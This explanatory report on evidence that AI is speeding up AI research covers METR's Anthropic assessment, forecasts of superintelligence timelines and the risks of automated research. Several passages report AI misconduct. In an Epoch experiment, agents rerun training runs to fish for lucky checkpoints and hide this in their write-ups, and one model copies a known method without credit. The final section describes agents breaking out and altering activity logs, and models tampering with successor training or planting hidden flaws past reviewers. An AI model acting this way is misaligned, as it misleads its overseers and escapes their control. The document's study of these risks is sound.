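Redwood Research wrote that, if taken literally, the number would mean Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including the thinking and the meetings. The Redwood author thought a gain that large very unlikely. METR (2026) had earlier objected to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

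The best-known evidence of that difficulty is a 2025 randomised trial by METR, in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and not on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it was making them faster. The trial used early-2025 tools, so the 19% figure doesn't apply to current models, but newer models don't make people better at judging whether AI speeds them up.

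METR then tried to repeat the trial and found that the design no longer worked well. In February, METR (2026) reported that between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The data were therefore missing the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thought its new estimate of the benefit was probably too low.

Saving time on a task is also different from doing more valuable work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted it would do so by 2.5 in March 2027. People give AI the tasks it does quickly, which often aren't the most important ones.

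A newer study design gives every participant AI, which avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without it. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain between models released months apart. However, AI is well suited to clearly scored work like speeding up a script, and the pilot didn't measure how either group would have done without AI.

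### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR asked for access to Anthropic's internal data to find out whether all this activity produces better models faster, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

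METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026) noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff involved shared the central judgment.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 after it, the ratio would be 1.9.

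| METR's estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main result, growth since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical error within one method. The wider range matters more because a value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations for the lower result with all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may be understated, which could make its later growth look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which leaves less room to measure what the newest models can do.

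Public models alone show much less acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's own index rose at about the same pace in 2026 as in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress, but that the newer internal models rule this out. Adding the internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times, from about 1.7 in a document Anthropic had published with an earlier model. This difference makes sense because companies use their best models internally before they sell them, but it means the case for acceleration depends on systems few outsiders can test. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

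METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

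Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80%. It had the right to remove any non-public information, and it wanted to withhold what could help other developers. METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

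Two details of the process affect how far readers should trust METR's judgment. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety work and making models more capable. One METR team member had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed both facts itself and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. On balance, its estimate deserves more weight than the companies' own figures, but less than a result that others could reproduce.

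### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy ties safety measures to what the company's models can do. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaching this threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more compute or other inputs.

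In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement. Brinsa describes the private version of Anthropic's report, which METR read. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

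In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

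Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her reading is reasonable, though METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold and its range extends well above and below. The rule about causes also leaves room for disagreement. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

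Anthropic's August wording also made a different comparison, between progress with AI and progress without it. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI might by now be slower than it used to be. AI could then be doubling the pace of research even though that pace is less than twice the old one.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast. Her argument has three steps.

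She begins with the fact that models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to supply all of the extra progress. Let total progress at the old pace be 1 a year, of which algorithms supply a share s and compute supplies 1 − s. When the total rises to 2, compute still supplies 1 − s, so algorithms must supply 1 + s. They have therefore sped up by:

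(1 + s) / s = 1 + 1/s

Algorithms now improve 3 times as fast as before if they used to supply half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra thinks a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI hasn't increased their supply of chips. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally, so research speed is proportional to the square root of labour × compute. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast with the same compute would therefore take 4 to 9 times as much labour.

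The square comes from an exponent of 0.5 on labour, and Redwood Research regards anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as plausible. The results differ a lot over that range:

| Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labour needed if the exponent is 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 2.5 times | 21 times | 6.3 times | 3.7 times |
| 3 times | 39 times | 9 times | 4.8 times |

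The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for scarce experiments to some extent. If the elasticity of substitution between them were as low as 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the speed of research, so extra labour alone could not have made algorithms improve 2.5 times faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but if compute for experiments has grown faster than before, researchers needed less help from AI to reach that speed.

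Finally, Cotra argues that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and chips made up for easy ideas running out. To hold a faster pace, labour has to keep growing faster too, so the speed-up needed today is larger than it was at the start. She estimates that today's figure is roughly ten times, but says that much more or much less is plausible.

The growth model, with r set to 1, provides a check on this step. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year, algorithms suddenly start to improve 2.5 times as fast, and labour has an exponent of 0.5. The labour needed is about 6 times the normal amount at the start, 14 times after three months, 32 times after six months, and about 170 times after a year. Cotra's figure therefore fits an acceleration that AI has driven for only a few months. Nobody believes that Anthropic's researchers work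 170 times as fast, so if the faster pace lasted all year, something else must explain part of it. The non-AI factors that METR suspects in late 2025 could contribute. Ideas may also run out more slowly than the model assumes, but even with r at 1.89, the highest of the published central estimates, the labour needed after a year is still about 36 times the normal amount.

A tenfold speed-up of labour is much better than having ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day outside. They think, read and type ten times as fast, with no extra colleagues to coordinate. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic this speed-up.

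She finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate that internal models give a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is striking but weak evidence, since people in METR's survey reported much larger gains in speed than in value. The change would also be very fast. Redwood's author thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely when Anthropic reported it for March, and Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Either such forecasts were much too low, or the twofold acceleration is partly an artefact of benchmarks.

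### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. It would compound if faster researchers built better models sooner and those models sped up the researchers again.

A simple example gives the same date. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the pace doubles again after each year's worth of progress at the old rate. The first year's worth takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks, and so on. All the steps together fit into 12 months.

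METR's measurement doesn't show that progress behaves like this. A straight line fitted to the scores since October 2025 has a single slope, so the ratio of 1.9 measures one increase in pace, not whether the pace is still rising. The date also depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace, which nobody has measured. If it takes two years of progress at the old pace instead of one, which is about what Anthropic achieved in the past year, the series adds up to two years.

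The prediction's plausibility also depends on how far away superintelligence is. In the 12-month example, the first five steps take more than 11 months and bring only five years of progress at the old pace. If superintelligence is five such years away, the prediction is merely aggressive. If it is twenty years away, the twentieth step would have to take about 30 seconds, even though training a leading model takes three months. No capability scale marks where superintelligence begins, so data can't yet show which estimate is right.

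Bottlenecks might interrupt the series earlier. Jones argues that AI's effect on research depends on what share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The companies have now published a good deal on the first two. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. In Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate, AI progress would slow if companies stopped adding chips and people. Companies are still adding both, so acceleration could continue for now even if that estimate is right.

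Naive compounding is therefore a poor forecast, but it points to a real danger. If METR and Cotra are roughly right, a few more months of feedback could change the pace of research more than all of 2025 did, and people outside the companies would see the evidence late.

### Can agents do the research alone?

So far AI has mostly sped up the work of researchers, who still decide what to try and judge the results. Full automation would require agents to make those decisions and judgments too, and experiments on this have had mixed results.

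In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had outperformed two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

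*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test set by Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

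Neither Sol nor Fable 5 invented anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training time and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, Sol's share fell to 15% of SDPO's improvement, and most of this seemed to come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

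Both models also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. Both models described their methods at length as if they were new and useful. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand, which uses up some of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

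Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which made the task easier. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it, got several bad results and gave up. In a further test, Fable 5 received the paper's full text. None of these attempts matched the paper's original result. Besides lacking ideas, the agents therefore struggled to carry out one that was already known to work.

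The test covers one technique, and Epoch AI expects models to improve quickly at it. The result is also compatible with METR's findings, since METR agrees that AI can't yet make major contributions to training on its own. Anthropic argues that this limit may matter less than it seems, because breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Anthropic says Claude does well. If people only choose research directions and AI does everything else, each person can steer far more research than before.

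That arrangement works only if people can trust or check the work. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and in a retrospective test this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Agents that hide that a good result came from a lucky rerun would make that bottleneck worse, because reviewers would have to repeat experiments as well as read the code.

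## What do forecasters expect, and how well have they done?

By late 2026, prominent forecasters were giving dates from 2027 to 2040 for AI that outperforms people. They disagreed less than those dates suggest, because some were forecasting superintelligence and others the automation of every job. Over the past 18 months, most people who made checkable forecasts about AI underestimated its progress. But in earlier decades, people repeatedly predicted human-level machines far too early.

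### Surveys, panels and platforms

A widely quoted estimate from a 2023 survey of AI researchers is a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey, by AI Impacts, questioned people who publish at leading AI conferences and excluded roles such as jury member, where being human is the point. AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each of 1,714 answers and averaged the curves. The 2022 survey had given a date of 2060.

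Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than their 50% date for every task. This gap is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation too. Many respondents probably either hadn't thought about how the two questions fit together or pictured something much more demanding when they read about whole jobs.

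The forecast also depends on how the survey answers are analysed. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions about tasks and occupations and reports that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave answers from 1% to 60% for 2048. A journalist could therefore cite the same survey as showing that researchers think full automation is as likely as not by 2047, or unlikely by 2048. Neither version is much use as a forecast now, because the respondents answered before reasoning models and useful agents existed.

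Panels surveyed every month can give more up-to-date forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that compares the views of computer scientists, economists and technologists with those of the general public. Many of its questions concern numbers that anyone can check later, such as benchmark scores.

Questions about the general state of AI are harder to write. The institute originally reported a LEAP result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP* quotes the corrected version, in which the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario is the closest match. These claims differ because an expert could answer 23% either from certainty that 2030 will be ambiguous and 23% of the panel will call it rapid, or from seeing a 23% chance of progress so fast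 that the whole panel agrees.

Platforms where anyone can post a forecast, such as Metaculus, have a related problem. Their questions need exact criteria, and AI could meet those criteria without being what forecasters had in mind. In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, gave a 30% chance on Metaculus of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. He interpreted this as AI matching top experts at everything, but AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* notes that the question might be settled before then. His colleague Eli Lifland gave a median of 2041 for "weakly general AI" on the same site in 2020, and thinks his date for AGI was probably later.

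### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys record forecasters' dates but little of the reasoning behind them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

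Twenty of the 25 said that automated AI research was one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would make other dangers worse, and many feared that progress would outpace people's ability to understand or regulate it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of AI recursively improving itself, though 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most commonly about compute. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Epoch AI's later experiment with training methods only partly supports this expectation, since its agents struggled with both.

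The interviewees also disagreed about whether companies would release models capable of doing research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep these models to themselves and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected secrecy said that selling such a model would help a company's rivals and take compute away from its own researchers. Others said that the companies need the revenue.

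Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Both groups had explanations for the difference. A former researcher at a leading company said that people inside had watched several years of objections turn out to be false. One academic described a culture in which people assume that anyone who isn't critical doesn't know enough, and another said that raising an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, which partly explains why researchers there agree with each other.

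The study is better at explaining the disagreement than at measuring how many researchers hold each view. About one in seven invitees took part. Field and colleagues recruited some because they had published on self-improving AI, and others through personal contacts and recommendations. One author alone developed the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted the transcripts into some of them.

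### The *AI 2027* scenario

The most influential dated forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), is a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 its customers get their first agents, which are impressive but unreliable. By the end of the year the company is building the largest data centres ever seen. During 2027 it goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings, one in which development slows and one in which the race continues.

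The year 2027 was the group's mode, meaning the single most likely year. The group's medians were later, but many readers took 2027 to be the date it expected. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 50% thinly over the following decades. Their most likely year would be 2027, but their median would be the end of 2029, and they would see a 75% chance of AGI not arriving by the end of 2027.

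The group published new forecasts around the end of 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, which is a substantial delay, but several newspapers reported a longer one because they compared the old mode with a new median.

The later updates are hard to compare because the group also changed which event it emphasised. An "Automated Coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is AI so capable that the company would prefer a fully automated research staff to the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is far above the median human.

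| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

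The dates moved later in 2025 and then earlier throughout 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

A forecaster's median is also a poor guide to which dates would surprise them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo's equivalent range was January 2027 to April 2030. They disagreed much more about how late it could arrive than about how early.

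The August update includes a simple calculation that shows how sensitive these dates are. It starts with how many times faster AI makes software engineers, which Kokotajlo put at 2. He assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Both dates rely on people's estimates of their own speed-up, which METR's trials give good reason to distrust.

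The group also graded its own scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on a popular coding benchmark had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, which would put fully automated coding in December 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. By August, the group had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

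The story was less accurate about how progress would happen. In it, OpenBrain trains "Agent-1" with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, whereas most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶. Better algorithms produced much of the progress that came from larger training runs in the story.

### Dates shorten in November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) used it to calculate that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate without AI, about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, in even the group's most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%. The group's members all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually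 everything before 2028.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for the past year and a half that models are less useful at work because they learn poorly, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

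Other forecasters changed their estimates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave a somewhat under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also thought that many forecasters were correcting a mistake they should have noticed months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal progress. In a conversation published on 27 November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

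| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 by November 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually everything | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
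| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Erdil's two answers are compatible because AI could outperform every expert years before companies had the robots, chips and power stations to automate all work. It would be a mistake to quote his 2040 estimate as a date for superintelligence, or Christiano's one-in-three estimate as a prediction that it will arrive next year.

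The November forecasts are also less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest influence on their update. They tried several methods of extrapolation, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several of these methods start from data about Anthropic, so any error in that data would affect all of those methods. Forecasters also influence one another. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already been moving his dates earlier, and he writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's interview pushed him further towards thinking that enormous changes could be only months away.

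*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the best objection to the update. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that AI research will be automated soon, but doubt that the resulting systems would quickly master fields where data are scarce and good work is hard to recognise. METR measured how much AI helps with AI research and has no evidence on that later step, so the objection would hold even if its numbers were exactly right. Tadepalli also suspects that more compute for experiments caused part of the acceleration at Anthropic, in which case AI contributed less to it.

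Most of these forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If someone gives superintelligence a 50% chance by 2028 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, their overall probability is 35%.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts made since early 2025 with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd thinks people would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

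| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
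| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast was the worst, 28 years too late. The researchers made it in December 2024, less than two years before OpenAI announced its model's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd did little better. He gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027 because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

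Todd gives two reasons for his other errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects a score of 10% to rise only to 12% will be much too pessimistic.

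Forecasters were too cautious about some things, but most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

### Earlier predictions of human-level AI

Todd's scorecard covers a period in which optimistic forecasts did unusually well. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) also quotes Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, reportedly made almost the same claim about the median human that this report considers, predicting that a machine would have "the general intelligence of an average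 human being" in three to eight years.

The archive collects only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it can't show how often such predictions fail. Unlike Simon and Minsky, today's forecasters also have systems that already do a wide range of professional tasks, and years of data on how fast those systems improve. But data don't guarantee a good forecast. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the exponential growth of computing power to predict humanlike computers by around 2010. Computing power did grow exponentially, but that alone wasn't enough to produce humanlike computers by then.

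### Do company leaders exaggerate?

AI companies need investors, customers and staff, who are easier to attract if superintelligence seems close. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that this depends on managing investors' expectations. More sceptical interviewees said this rewards exaggeration.

The leaders' most quotable predictions have done worse than Todd's summary suggests. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses were Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that agents would join the workforce in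 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

What Amodei and Altman predicted mostly happened, but later than they said. By the summer of 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and agents at OpenAI were running for more hours than its researchers worked. Musk's miss is more serious, because AI is still not smarter than everyone at everything, and he soon changed his date to 2026. Five predictions are too few to calculate a meaningful success rate, and those in the ledger were deliberately chosen as the most prominent.

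The incentive to exaggerate doesn't explain why some people outside the companies give even earlier dates. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now expects superintelligence in 2027, sooner than Altman does. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, but he wants the companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can keep their models and research secrets safe, a position that doesn't promote their products. Such people have other reasons to sound urgent, since warnings bring attention to their work, but they don't profit from selling more AI.

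How much to discount a company leader's claim should depend on whether anyone can check it. Outsiders will quickly find out if a leader exaggerates a benchmark score or next year's revenue. Nobody can check a statement that a company has "basically" built AGI, so the incentive to exaggerate should matter most for claims like that.

### Does this accuracy carry over to superintelligence?

The past 18 months amount to a single test of whether the fast trend since 2024 would continue. It did, so everyone who expected this did well on mathematics, programming and revenue. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same people would have been wrong about nearly all of these, and superforecasters might have been the most accurate. The first group's correct forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of skill than their number suggests.

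Being "slightly" too optimistic can also mean very different things over longer periods. Altman's "few thousand days" from September 2024 end in December 2032 if they mean 3,000 days. Todd's example of six months turning into 18 could mean that leaders' forecasts run up to a year late, which would push the date to as late as December 2033, or that everything takes up to three times as long as they say, which would push it to as late as 2049. Forecasts over a few months can't show which correction is right.

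Superintelligence also depends on things these forecasts didn't test. Forecasters could predict benchmark scores by extending a trend, but to predict superintelligence they have to judge whether automated research will accelerate and whether its gains will reach work that is hard to score. But the mathematics result should make people less confident about barriers that exist mainly in theory. Most researchers thought that solving a famous open problem required something AI would lack for decades, and they were proved wrong within two years.

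The November update is a reason for caution about both early and late dates. Lifland and his colleagues study this question full-time. Their model's probability for a certain level of acceleration was below 4%, and three months later they believed that level had arrived. Anyone using such a model to forecast ten years ahead should expect more surprises of that size, and some of them could be delays.

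## What conditions are attached to a good outcome?

Most company leaders who predict superintelligence within a decade say a good outcome depends on certain conditions. They want developers to solve alignment, limit the pace of progress, coordinate with rivals and governments, accept outside inspection, share the benefits and give the public a say. These conditions address three dangers: losing control of AI, AI that improves faster than society can adapt, and a concentration of power. Some critics reply that the conditions are too vague to bind anyone. Others say nobody should build superintelligence with present methods.

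### Three dangers

People could lose control of AI because they stop taking part in building it. Chan and colleagues argue that as AI takes over research, the remaining staff will have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. They would then have to rely on AI to oversee AI, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. A misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor or escape onto outside computers. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke out and tried to alter the records of their own activity. More capable agents might keep running in networks that people can't shut down, and the worst possible result is human extinction.

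Even good oversight can fail over many rounds. Suppose an AI tries to plant a hidden flaw in each of ten successive models, and reviewers have an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt. They will catch all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Fast AI progress could be dangerous even if every AI did exactly what its users asked, because some defences can't speed up as much as the threats. Chan and colleagues compare computer security with biology. Attacking and repairing software are both digital work, so AI could accelerate both. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine, then give it to one person at a time. If AI progress became ten times faster and a vaccination campaign still took a year, AI would advance as much during the campaign as it would have in ten years at the old pace.

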